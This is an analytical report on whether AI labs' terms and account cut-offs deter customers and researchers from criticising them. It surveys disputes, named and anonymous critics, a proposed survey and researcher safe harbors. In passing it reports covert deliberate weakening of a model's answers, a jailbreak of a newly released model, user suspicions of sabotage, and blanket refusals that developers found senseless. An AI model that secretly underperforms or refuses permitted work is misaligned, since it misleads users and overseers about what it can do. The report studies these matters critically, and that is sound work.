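The startup would also struggle to recover its losses. Say it has paid the lab $120,000 over the past year, and a month without access costs it $170,000 in sales. Anthropic's terms exclude lost sales, cap other damages at the $120,000 it paid, and rule out liability for suspensions. OpenAI sets similar limits but makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The startup could therefore try to claim the full $170,000 if it could prove that OpenAI had deliberately suspended it without grounds. The claim would fail if OpenAI could show a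 real breach.

These terms give labs powers that they may never use against a critic. Many ordinary software contracts let the supplier end them without a reason, usually because the supplier wants to be able to retire products or drop unprofitable customers. A startup's founders may not have read the clause, in which case it can't be why they stay quiet.

### Buying the same model from a cloud company

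Companies can also buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, but Anthropic's rules still apply. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock ban reverse engineering and building competing products, and Anthropic (2024) applied the same bans on Vertex. Customers must also follow the cloud company's policies, so either company could cut them off.

Buying through a cloud platform gives a critic some privacy. Anthropic says it cannot access customers' inputs or outputs through the technology it supplies to Bedrock and Vertex, so it would not see the startup running its 500 contracts. However, Anthropic may keep and review customers' data for a group of "Covered Models", even when customers use them through a cloud platform. These are presumably the powerful models to which its unpopular 30-day retention rule applies. A critic therefore probably can't use a cloud platform to test Anthropic's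 best models without Anthropic noticing.

In 2025, Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure under its own contract. A company that bought them only from Microsoft had not agreed to OpenAI's publicity clause, so that clause did not stop it from describing its experience with the models, though Microsoft's terms might.

### Why suppliers want these terms

Bad tests can seriously damage a product. The startup may have given the model a single line of instructions or used an older, cheaper version, and the lab's engineers might be able to cut the error rate from 18 percent to 3 percent with a better prompt. Amazon's condition that testers disclose their methods deals with this problem quite well, because anyone can repeat the test and publish a reply. Requiring consent goes further than the problem justifies, because a supplier can then block accurate tests as easily as misleading ones.

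Copying is a more serious worry for AI labs than it was for database companies. Through a technique called distillation, a rival can train its own model on another model's answers and gain some of that model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. This is a good argument for OpenAI's ban on using outputs to train competing models, but a weaker one for Anthropic's ban on competing products in general, because a contract-review tool can compete with Anthropic's without copying anything from Claude.

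Delaying publication can also be reasonable in some cases. If a researcher publishes a method of getting dangerous instructions out of a model before the lab has fixed the weakness, other people can use it. OpenAI therefore asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately through its disclosure programme. But its publication policy sets no date after which they may publish, so researchers can't tell from it how long to wait if the lab is slow to act.

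## Cases in which AI labs cut off or restricted customers

Frontier labs have cut off or restricted customers many times. Several facts help show whether criticism played a part: what the customer lost, how much warning it had, the lab's stated reason, the customer's account, whether the customer had criticised the lab before, and how the dispute ended. Anthropic appears in most of the well-documented disputes, though OpenAI and Google have also cut off customers. Anthropic has had more occasions for conflict because it sells a lot of API access and its coding tool competes with its customers' products. Reporters may also have watched it more closely.

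### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity that the coding startup Windsurf bought directly from it for three Claude models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), written before Cognition bought the company. At the time, Windsurf was earning about $100 million a year, and OpenAI was reportedly buying it for $3 billion. Windsurf found some capacity elsewhere, withdrew the models from free accounts unless users brought their own API key, and discounted Google's Gemini by 25 percent. Ramzanali and Rajan note that some frustrated users left for competitors.

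Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained within days that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf had already said that it was always willing to pay and wanted to keep recommending Claude, and had warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm many other companies. Nothing suggests that Windsurf had criticised Anthropic before the cut.

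OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. By July 16, every paying Windsurf user had access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones Windsurf had lost. Access returned after the tie to OpenAI ended, even though Windsurf's public complaint was still on its website. This fits Anthropic's stated reason much better than it fits retaliation, although the change of owner may also have helped restore access.

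Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API on August 1, 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) mentions no warning period. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, which it called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI answered that labs routinely compare their models with rivals'. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models at coding, writing and safety, and it called the decision disappointing. The two companies were already fierce competitors, so any earlier criticism by OpenAI would be weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

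Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and later that month the two labs published safety tests of each other's models. So the cut-off left some room for outside scrutiny. But Anthropic decides what counts as benchmarking. An engineer who asks Claude to solve 1,000 programming problems may be measuring Claude, looking for ways to improve GPT-5, or both.

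In January 2026 Anthropic also restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another company's coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic was blocking its customer's customer. The motive again appears to be competition, since xAI trains its own models. A critic who buys through an intermediary can't count on avoiding a lab's attention.

### OpenClaw and its creator's account

OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model act as a personal agent that can do tasks such as browsing the web, managing a calendar and answering messages. Until April 4, 2026, people could run it on Claude with a flat-rate subscription. Anthropic then required them to pay for that use separately, which raised some users' costs by a factor of 10 to 50, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger,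 and the investor Dave Morin said they tried to negotiate but got only a week's delay.

Anthropic said its subscriptions weren't built for this kind of use, and the costs support that. A single OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at API prices, while the most expensive subscription cost $200 a month. Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all such outside tools within weeks, and it softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed tool and then shutting out open-source software. The subscriptions still covered Claude Code, so the change did benefit Anthropic's own product.

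Steinberger had joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier. In January, Anthropic had objected to the software's original name, Clawdbot, because it sounded like Claude. The reports don't mention him publicly attacking Anthropic before the new billing rule. But he was a prominent critic by the morning of April 10, when Anthropic suspended his account.

Anthropic's notice suspending the account of OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger cited "suspicious activity". Steinberger posted a screenshot and wrote that the suspension would make it harder to keep OpenClaw working with Claude (Speak, *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude*, 2026). An Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help, and Steinberger had his account back within hours (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity*, 2026).

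Google had already restricted OpenClaw use more severely. In February 2026, apparently without warning, it blocked the accounts of subscribers who used OpenClaw to reach the models behind Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Some were paying about $250 a month. Varun Mohan, who had been Windsurf's chief executive when Anthropic cut it off and now worked on Antigravity, said this use was degrading the service for everyone else. He promised a way for people who hadn't known the rule to regain access. Steinberger called Google's response draconian and said he would drop support for Antigravity. Google blocked these users because of the software they ran, regardless of what they had said about the company.

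### OpenAI's cut-offs over misuse

In its best-known cases, OpenAI restricted customers because of what they had built. In 2021 it withdrew GPT-3 from Project December, a website where people could talk to chatbots that imitated the dead. OpenAI had given the site's developer, Jason Rohrer, a few days to accept conditions that included content filters and monitoring. He refused, argued that the rules were paternalistic, and kept the site going on a weaker model. Rohrer disagreed with OpenAI before he lost access, but he would presumably have kept it if he had accepted the conditions while continuing to object.

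In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a startup that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning and impersonating real people without their consent. Delphi took the bot down. The company had no known history of criticising OpenAI.

The case of the toy company FoloToy is more relevant to outside scrutiny. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG published tests of FoloToy's talking teddy bear, which ran on an OpenAI model. During the tests, the bear discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear, spent about a week on a safety review, and then put it back on sale. PIRG had criticised OpenAI but lost nothing, and FoloToy had not criticised OpenAI.

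OpenAI had good reason to act, and the suspension probably protected children. But it gives companies that build on OpenAI's models a reason to hide failures, even if OpenAI doesn't mind criticism. A company that publishes an embarrassing answer from its own product may be publishing evidence that it has broken OpenAI's rules.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within hours, researchers noticed a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to this paragraph, if the model detected a request for help with developing frontier language models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. The paragraph was the only warning customers had. Under Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, users saw a notice when a weaker model took over.

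According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to weaken the answers in three ways. It could alter the user's instructions before they reached the model, adjust the model's internal signals while it ran, or apply a small retrained add-on. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It said the aim was to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

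Researchers and policy experts objected immediately. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and had been using Anthropic's models in his research, calling the hidden limits "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the limits strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead a research team at Anthropic, worried about the effect on people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

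Some of these people, especially the advocates of open models, had criticised Anthropic before. But the limits applied to everyone who asked for this kind of help, so they can't have been a punishment for critics. Lambert's reaction is also some evidence against a chilling effect, because he attacked Anthropic by name while saying he needed its models for his work. However, Goldman doesn't present any of the four as speaking for a company that sells a product built on Claude.

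Anthropic agreed within 48 hours to make the safeguard visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and interrupt fewer innocent requests. It had hidden the safeguard to release the model quickly, and "that was the wrong tradeoff". An older model, Opus 4.8, would now visibly take over flagged requests, and API customers would receive a reason. Anthropic updated the system card to match. It kept the restriction, which Willison, a software developer, thought it should have dropped.

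A hidden limit damages outside scrutiny in a way that an open refusal does not. Suppose a university team had tested how well Fable 5 could design experiments for training language models, and got poor results. The team could not have known whether the model or the safeguard was responsible, and it might have unknowingly published a false result. Customers also can't complain about a limit they can't see, and they found out about this one because Anthropic had documented it.

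With the launch, Anthropic also introduced a rule that it would keep chats for 30 days. The rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing, and companies could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic said it needed the records to detect misuse and new kinds of attack, and would not train models on them.

Customers complained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced safeguards for businesses on September 1, with the launch of Fable 5.1, and described them as equivalent to keeping no data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* treated the change as a concession to those complaints. The change took twelve weeks, compared with two days for the hidden limits, perhaps because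 Anthropic had to build a new monitoring system. Neither source mentions any penalty for the companies that complained.

On June 12, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended all access to its latest models to comply with a government order, according to The Information. A customer that depends on one lab can therefore also lose access because of that lab's disputes with its government.

### Suspicion after Fable 5

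By November 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, which anyone may use, as having strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for the other form, Mythos. A researcher who runs into one of these safeguards at least knows that it exists and whom to ask about it.

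Users still accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and Anthropic denied in November that it had trained the model to do so. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, points to a more ordinary explanation in Anthropic's system card, which reports that Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63 percent of one set of research tests. Customers who see a model give up cannot easily tell whether the cause is a defect or a policy, and after June they have some reason to suspect a policy.

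Outside testing could help settle such suspicions. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and a task adapted from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A model that secretly underperformed on all AI research would probably not have done so well. But METR tested an early version of Mythos, which may not behave like the Fable that ordinary customers use, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

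Open restrictions also cause anger, but customers can dispute them. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Constantin (2026) reports that developers found in autumn 2026 that Claude Code refused to help recreate existing games, even when a client had commissioned the work. One developer described "a blanket category rule against 'games'". The developers could name the rule, give examples and ask for an exemption.

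### Whether any customer lost access for criticising a lab

None of these cases shows a lab withdrawing access because of criticism. The labs gave other reasons, which mostly fit the facts. Anthropic treated Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI as competitors or allies of competitors. Cost explains most of the OpenClaw dispute, and OpenAI acted against Delphi and FoloToy over misuse. A lab that wanted to punish a critic probably wouldn't admit it, though Apple cited public criticism by Epic Games' chief executive when it closed one of the company's developer accounts in 2024.

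Steinberger's suspension comes closest to a case of retaliation. It followed his criticism by less than a week, and Anthropic gave only a vague reason. But he worked for a rival and was testing unusual software that an automated filter could easily have flagged as suspicious. The best evidence would be a comparison with other developers who were using Claude in the same way that morning and had said nothing about Anthropic, but nobody has published one. If their accounts stayed open, retaliation would be more plausible.

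Mistaken suspensions are also common. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000 of them, or about 230 a day, according to figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). If 500 well-known critics of Anthropic had Claude accounts, and its filters wrongly suspended one account in 1,000 every six months, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one critic would lose access by accident in that time. People would hear about that suspension but not about the thousands of others.

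Anthropic may have reversed itself quickly because it had made an honest mistake or because people were watching. Either way, an unknown developer could not have expected such a fast response. Only about one appeal in ten succeeded, although many of the failed appeals presumably came from spammers and others who had broken the rules.

### Why critics might still be careful

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a large customer that paid its bills, with only days to prepare. Founders of other coding startups might not have expected this. Maxwell Zeff, the reporter who questioned Kaplan at the conference, told him many startups had concluded that "Anthropic can just cut off access". A founder who has seen a lab do this over competition may reasonably wonder what else could lead it to cut off a customer.

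A lab could give a broad reason, such as scarce computing power or "suspicious activity," to hide retaliation. Other customers can't easily check such reasons, so a suspension soon after a critical post could frighten them even if it wasn't retaliation.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often AI labs cut off or restrict customers. Windsurf and OpenAI were well-known companies, and Steinberger had a large audience. A five-person startup that loses its account may get no coverage, and one that hopes to regain access has good reason not to seek any. Some customers never learn that a supplier has treated them badly. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a US Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had moved a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve an AI developer that was its partner. This came to light only because the regulator had access to the company's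 records.

Some incentives also favor disclosure. Journalists would be eager to report that a lab had silenced a critic, and a customer with no hope of getting its account back would have little to lose by telling them. The absence of a clear case is therefore some evidence that labs rarely punish critics openly. It is much weaker evidence that they rarely do so through slower service, smaller discounts or withheld early access, because a customer may not notice these penalties or be able to prove them.

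### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Labs can also pressure people who aren't their customers. In 2025, while defending against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits. Several had already opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company.

A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused it of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate critics of its position on a state AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Calvin said Musk was not funding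 it. Whether Musk funded Encode was relevant to the lawsuit, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about the bill.

The subpoenas threatened these groups' time, money and privacy, so a second model supplier would not have protected them. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also received a subpoena, said that insurers then refused to cover the group. Both Johnston and Calvin kept criticising OpenAI, and the subpoenas brought far more attention to their complaints. A company that depends on OpenAI might still take the episode as a sign of how OpenAI treats its opponents. Joshua Achiam, who depended on OpenAI as an employee and was its head of mission alignment, publicly questioned the subpoenas, and began by saying he was doing so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

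## Customers who criticise AI labs openly or anonymously

In 2026 several customers and business partners of frontier labs criticised them by name. This is the strongest evidence against a general chilling effect, because some of them were using the models of the labs they criticised. However, the most prominent critics run large companies that compete with the labs, and two of them made their best-known remarks in private.

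### Critics who gave their names

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Design, which seemed to compete with the design software of its partner Figma. Mike Krieger, who co-led the team that built it, had resigned from Figma's board three days earlier. *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma* (Konrad, 2026) reported that Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, praised Krieger at an exclusive industry event on April 20 but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." Field probably chose those words with care, since OpenAI's board used almost the same ones when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. But he was speaking to a limited audience, and the public knows of the remark because two attendees confirmed it.

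By July the Wall Street Journal was reporting that founders, software executives and researchers increasingly distrusted Anthropic. They objected to its competitive tactics, its guardrails and its lack of support for open-weight models, according to a syndicated copy, Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026). A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), names two of them. Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the note-taking company Notion, said some companies may have trusted Anthropic too much. Mark Suman, who runs the startup Maple, found it odd that Anthropic opposes distillation after training its own models on the whole internet without paying royalties. Anthropic replied that its measures were necessary to keep its models safe.

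Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, was much harsher. On July 1 he told CNBC that American companies were "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value while labs took their business knowledge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*. He was attacking OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology Palantir's own platform runs on, according to Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO has a blunt verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic*.

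Karp also had a lot to gain. Investors had worried that businesses would replace Palantir with models bought directly from the labs, and Palantir set out aggressively to counter that idea, according to Fortune (2026). Its shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the interview. Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat*, argued that the labs threaten most companies less than Karp claimed, but that Palantir itself has something to lose. A company may well publish criticism that also serves as advertising, despite some risk of punishment.

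Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and signed a multibillion-dollar agreement with Anthropic in 2025 (Infinity Compliance, *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*, a reposted interview). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has still criticised the labs repeatedly. In June 2026 he compared the possible effects of AI to the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial economies (The American Bazaar, 2026). In July he and other executives warned businesses against giving away too much to AI labs (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). These warnings were about labs in general, but in a meeting with engineers he complained specifically that Anthropic's Fable refuses requests in ways that make no sense for a creation tool (Tolomia, 2026, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions*).

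Small companies are a better test of whether dependence silences critics, because losing a supplier would hurt them most. Will Wilson, who runs the debugging startup Antithesis, told Semafor that companies need the labs' products to keep up but feel uncomfortable sending their intellectual property to somebody who "might be trying to replace you". He also said he was "not scared of Anthropic" and was loving Fable 5. A founder who feared Anthropic might say the same, but could more easily have declined the interview. In May a developer known as Theo complained publicly about a change in how Anthropic charged for outside tools such as his T3 Code, according to Mastra's *Anthropic Bought Stainless and Repriced the Agent SDK, while Notion Went Dev* (2026).

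There are fewer examples for OpenAI and Google than for Anthropic. Karp attacked OpenAI along with Anthropic, and Microsoft clashed with OpenAI over computing capacity, intellectual property and customers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was pitching its models to the same businesses that Microsoft wanted for Copilot. The nearest example for Google is Peter Steinberger, who called its blocking of OpenClaw users draconian, but he joined its rival OpenAI around the same time. Anthropic's new products had drawn reporters' attention to it, so the imbalance doesn't show that OpenAI's and Google's customers are happier or more afraid to criticise them.

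### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud business. It receives half of Anthropic's gross profit on those sales, according to reporting quoted by Parekh in *AI*. Yet Amazon reportedly prompted the government order that cut off every customer's access to Fable 5.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Soon after Fable 5's release on June 9, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about other labs' models too.

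Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes Amazon's role look more deliberate. It reports that Amazon called officials that night to share a report on the jailbreak, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Herrera and Nolan's account of Jassy's calls comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted Amazon's part to look unplanned. A source also told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns (Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026)).

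On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then barred the company from supplying either model to any foreign national without permission, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no good way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every lab would halt new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem when the company could have fixed it or paused access. Fable was back by July 2, according to Fortune.

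A large financial tie didn't stop Amazon from reporting a safety problem. But Anthropic depends on Amazon too, so Amazon had little reason to fear punishment, and neither account mentions any punishment. Amazon also never criticised Anthropic publicly. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often consult the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. The public learned about the report from unnamed sources.

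The outcome may discourage smaller customers from reporting problems. A startup whose product runs on Fable now has reason to think that reporting a serious flaw to officials could leave it without the model for weeks, even if Anthropic responds well.

### Customers who stayed anonymous

The Information reported on June 11 that Anthropic's industry-specific tools threatened companies that build products on Claude. Anthropic had introduced 13 such tools since February 2025. It used to tell customers before launching a product that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). This gives Anthropic considerable leverage, because a customer that learns of a rival product on launch day has no time to prepare. PYMNTS doesn't name any of the affected customers in its summary or explain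 why it leaves them out.

Other reports don't explain their sources' anonymity either. In Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), an unnamed developer was using Anthropic's tools less, partly because of warnings about AI from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, described startups' unease about the labs' pledges to slow AI development. Herrera and Nolan don't say why they withheld the names of the people who described Jassy's calls, and Konrad gives no reason when he introduces the two unnamed people who heard Field.

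In City AM's *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, a columnist describes meeting the unnamed technology chief of a major financial institution, who was "terrified of Claude". The executive feared that Claude would "devour all of us" by taking over other companies' business. This isn't good evidence of a chilling effect on criticism, because the columnist doesn't link that fear to the executive's anonymity and the institution was also considering other suppliers.

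The livid customers Karp described are also anonymous. He said chief executives had told him privately that they were getting "no value" from AI tools. They may have been wary of saying so publicly, but the only evidence comes from Karp, who competes with the labs, and Axios doesn't report him saying the executives feared them.

Only the adviser who spoke to Forlini about the 30-day rule gave a reason, his firm's work with Anthropic. The others could have had many reasons. Banks commonly require employees to get permission before talking to reporters, and guests at a private event may have promised not to repeat what they heard.

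The anonymous customers also don't seem harsher than the named ones, since hardly anyone was harsher than Karp, who spoke openly. If fear of criticising the labs were widespread, the anonymous customers should be harsher. But this is a weak test, because it compares different people with different complaints.

### What the critics complained about

The table below sorts the main named speakers roughly by company size. One is Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, who told Herrera and Nolan that he had used Claude in a demonstration to attack a computer with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays.

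| Speaker | Size | Model suppliers | Rival of the lab? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Among the world's largest companies | Many, plus its own models | Yes | Fable 5 jailbreak, reported privately |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Among the world's largest companies | At least OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Refusals, loss of know-how, labs' economic power |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | About $8.15 billion in expected 2026 revenue | Other companies' models | Yes | Price, poor value, use of customers' data |
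| Dylan Field, Figma | Large software company | Not stated | Yes | Lack of candour |
| Sarah Sachs, Notion | Software company | Not stated | Not stated | Too much trust in Anthropic |
| Danny Jenkins, ThreatLocker | Security company | Not stated | Not stated | Use of Claude for ransomware |
| Mark Suman, Maple | Startup | Not stated | Not stated | Double standard on copying |
| Will Wilson, Antithesis | Startup | Not stated | Possibly in future | Risk to intellectual property |
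| Theo, T3 Code | Small developer | Not stated | Yes, in coding tools | Price change |

Seven of the nine talked about prices, competition, trust or refusals. Only Jassy and Jenkins raised a safety failure, and neither did so as a public critic. Jassy spoke to officials, and Jenkins was arguing against the government's restrictions on Anthropic. Jenkins thought security teams should harden their systems because attackers would find weaknesses with or without AI.

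Several critics wanted the labs to be less cautious. Nadella objected to refusals, and Hornstein's startups were uneasy about a slowdown. The heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had all directly or indirectly criticised Amodei by August, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile by The Information. They complained that he had too much power, was too gloomy about AI or exaggerated the dangers of open models. These critics were arguing about safety policy, not telling the public about a fault in a model.

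Customers seem readier to talk about business than about safety failures, but fear of the lab is only one possible explanation. A company gets a bill every month but may never come across a dangerous failure. If it does, it may report the failure privately for other reasons, such as worry about its own buyers. The reporters were also mostly writing about competition.

### How many stayed silent, and whether critics were already leaving

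Named critics show that some customers will speak, but not how many won't. Suppose 600 of a lab's customers have a serious complaint and fear silences half of them. A reporter who needs six quotations can still choose from 300 willing critics, and the article would look much the same as if all 600 were willing to talk. Even a severe chilling effect could therefore make little difference to news coverage.

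The table can't be used to test the prediction that customers with a single supplier criticise that supplier less, because it doesn't list how many suppliers most of the smaller companies use. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, the companies whose suppliers are known, are also the largest. They might speak freely because they have alternatives, because labs need them, or because they compete with the labs.

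Some critics may also have spoken because they were already leaving and had little to lose. Founders in the Wall Street Journal report had moved spending to cheaper open-weight models, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026). On July 2, two weeks before the reports of Nadella's remarks on Fable, Axios reported that Microsoft was considering a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By October, Microsoft and Meta, two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers, were trying to cut their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, describes this as an effort to rely less on outside AI. None of these reports shows whether the customers decided to cut back before the criticism. Wilson, who was enjoying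 Fable 5, doesn't sound like a departing customer.

### A survey that could measure both

A survey of customers could estimate how many stay silent and whether those who criticise a lab are already about to leave it. A lab shouldn't run the survey, because customers who fear it would be unlikely to confide in it. A university could work with a corporate-card provider, whose payment records show which companies buy AI models and from whom. The provider could invite 4,000 of these companies to take part without telling the labs.

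The first survey questions should be whether the company found a fault in the past year that outsiders would want to know about, and whether the fault concerned price, reliability or safety. The next should be whether the company told the lab, told other customers, published the fault or did nothing, and why. The possible reasons listed should include lack of time, a quick fix by the lab, confidentiality, worry about the company's own buyers and fear of the lab.

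People may hide their fear even in a confidential survey, so the researchers could add a list experiment. Half the companies would see four ordinary statements, such as "we changed our main supplier this year", and say only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four plus "we kept quiet about a fault because we feared our supplier's reaction". If the averages were 2.0 and 2.1, about 10 percent of companies had kept quiet out of fear. If 40 percent had found a fault worth reporting, that 10 percent would be a quarter of them.

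This method protects individual answers but makes the result less precise. With 2,000 companies in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Researchers could also put the question directly to the companies that saw the shorter list, with a margin of little more than 1 point. If the list experiment gave a much higher figure than the direct question, companies were probably hiding their fear from the researchers too.

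To find out whether critics were already planning to leave before they spoke out, the researchers should ask the same companies every three months whether they plan to cut their spending on each supplier, and then record which companies criticise a supplier publicly. Asking only afterwards would be less reliable, because a company that has fallen out with its supplier may wrongly remember that it had already planned to leave. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 companies plan to leave and 40 of them speak out, compared with 72 of the 3,600 that plan to stay. Customers planning to leave would be five times as likely to criticise, but nearly two-thirds of the critics would be customers who planned to stay.

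The most frightened companies might not answer the survey at all. The payment records could help reveal this, because they show how many suppliers each invited company uses, whether or not it responds. If companies with one supplier replied much less often than companies with three, the survey would probably underestimate the fear.

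## Researchers who test AI models and social media platforms uninvited

Customers who criticised AI labs by name in 2026 mostly complained about prices, competition and trust. Researchers are more likely to find safety failures because they look for them, usually through ordinary accounts and without asking the lab. They have less to lose than a company whose product runs on one model, and publishing a serious fault can help their careers. If even researchers hold back because they fear a lab, some customers are probably staying quiet for the same reason.

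Much of the debate about uninvited testing goes back to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared the policies of seven AI developers and argued that the companies should adopt a safe harbor, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts.

### What seven developers promised in 2024

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" examines whether each of seven AI companies ran an access programme for researchers, paid for reports of security bugs, protected researchers from lawsuits, and explained its enforcement decisions. Six had terms that prohibited common kinds of safety research, such as jailbreaking. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed deliberate attacks on its model if people reported the harmful results immediately.

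| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explains blocked requests | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, some safety research | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its discretion | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
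| Cohere | Permits attacks on its model but makes no legal promise | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security holes, such as ways into someone else's account, but the promise didn't cover a researcher who got a model to write hate speech. Both companies also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing an account, which is the likelier punishment for most researchers.

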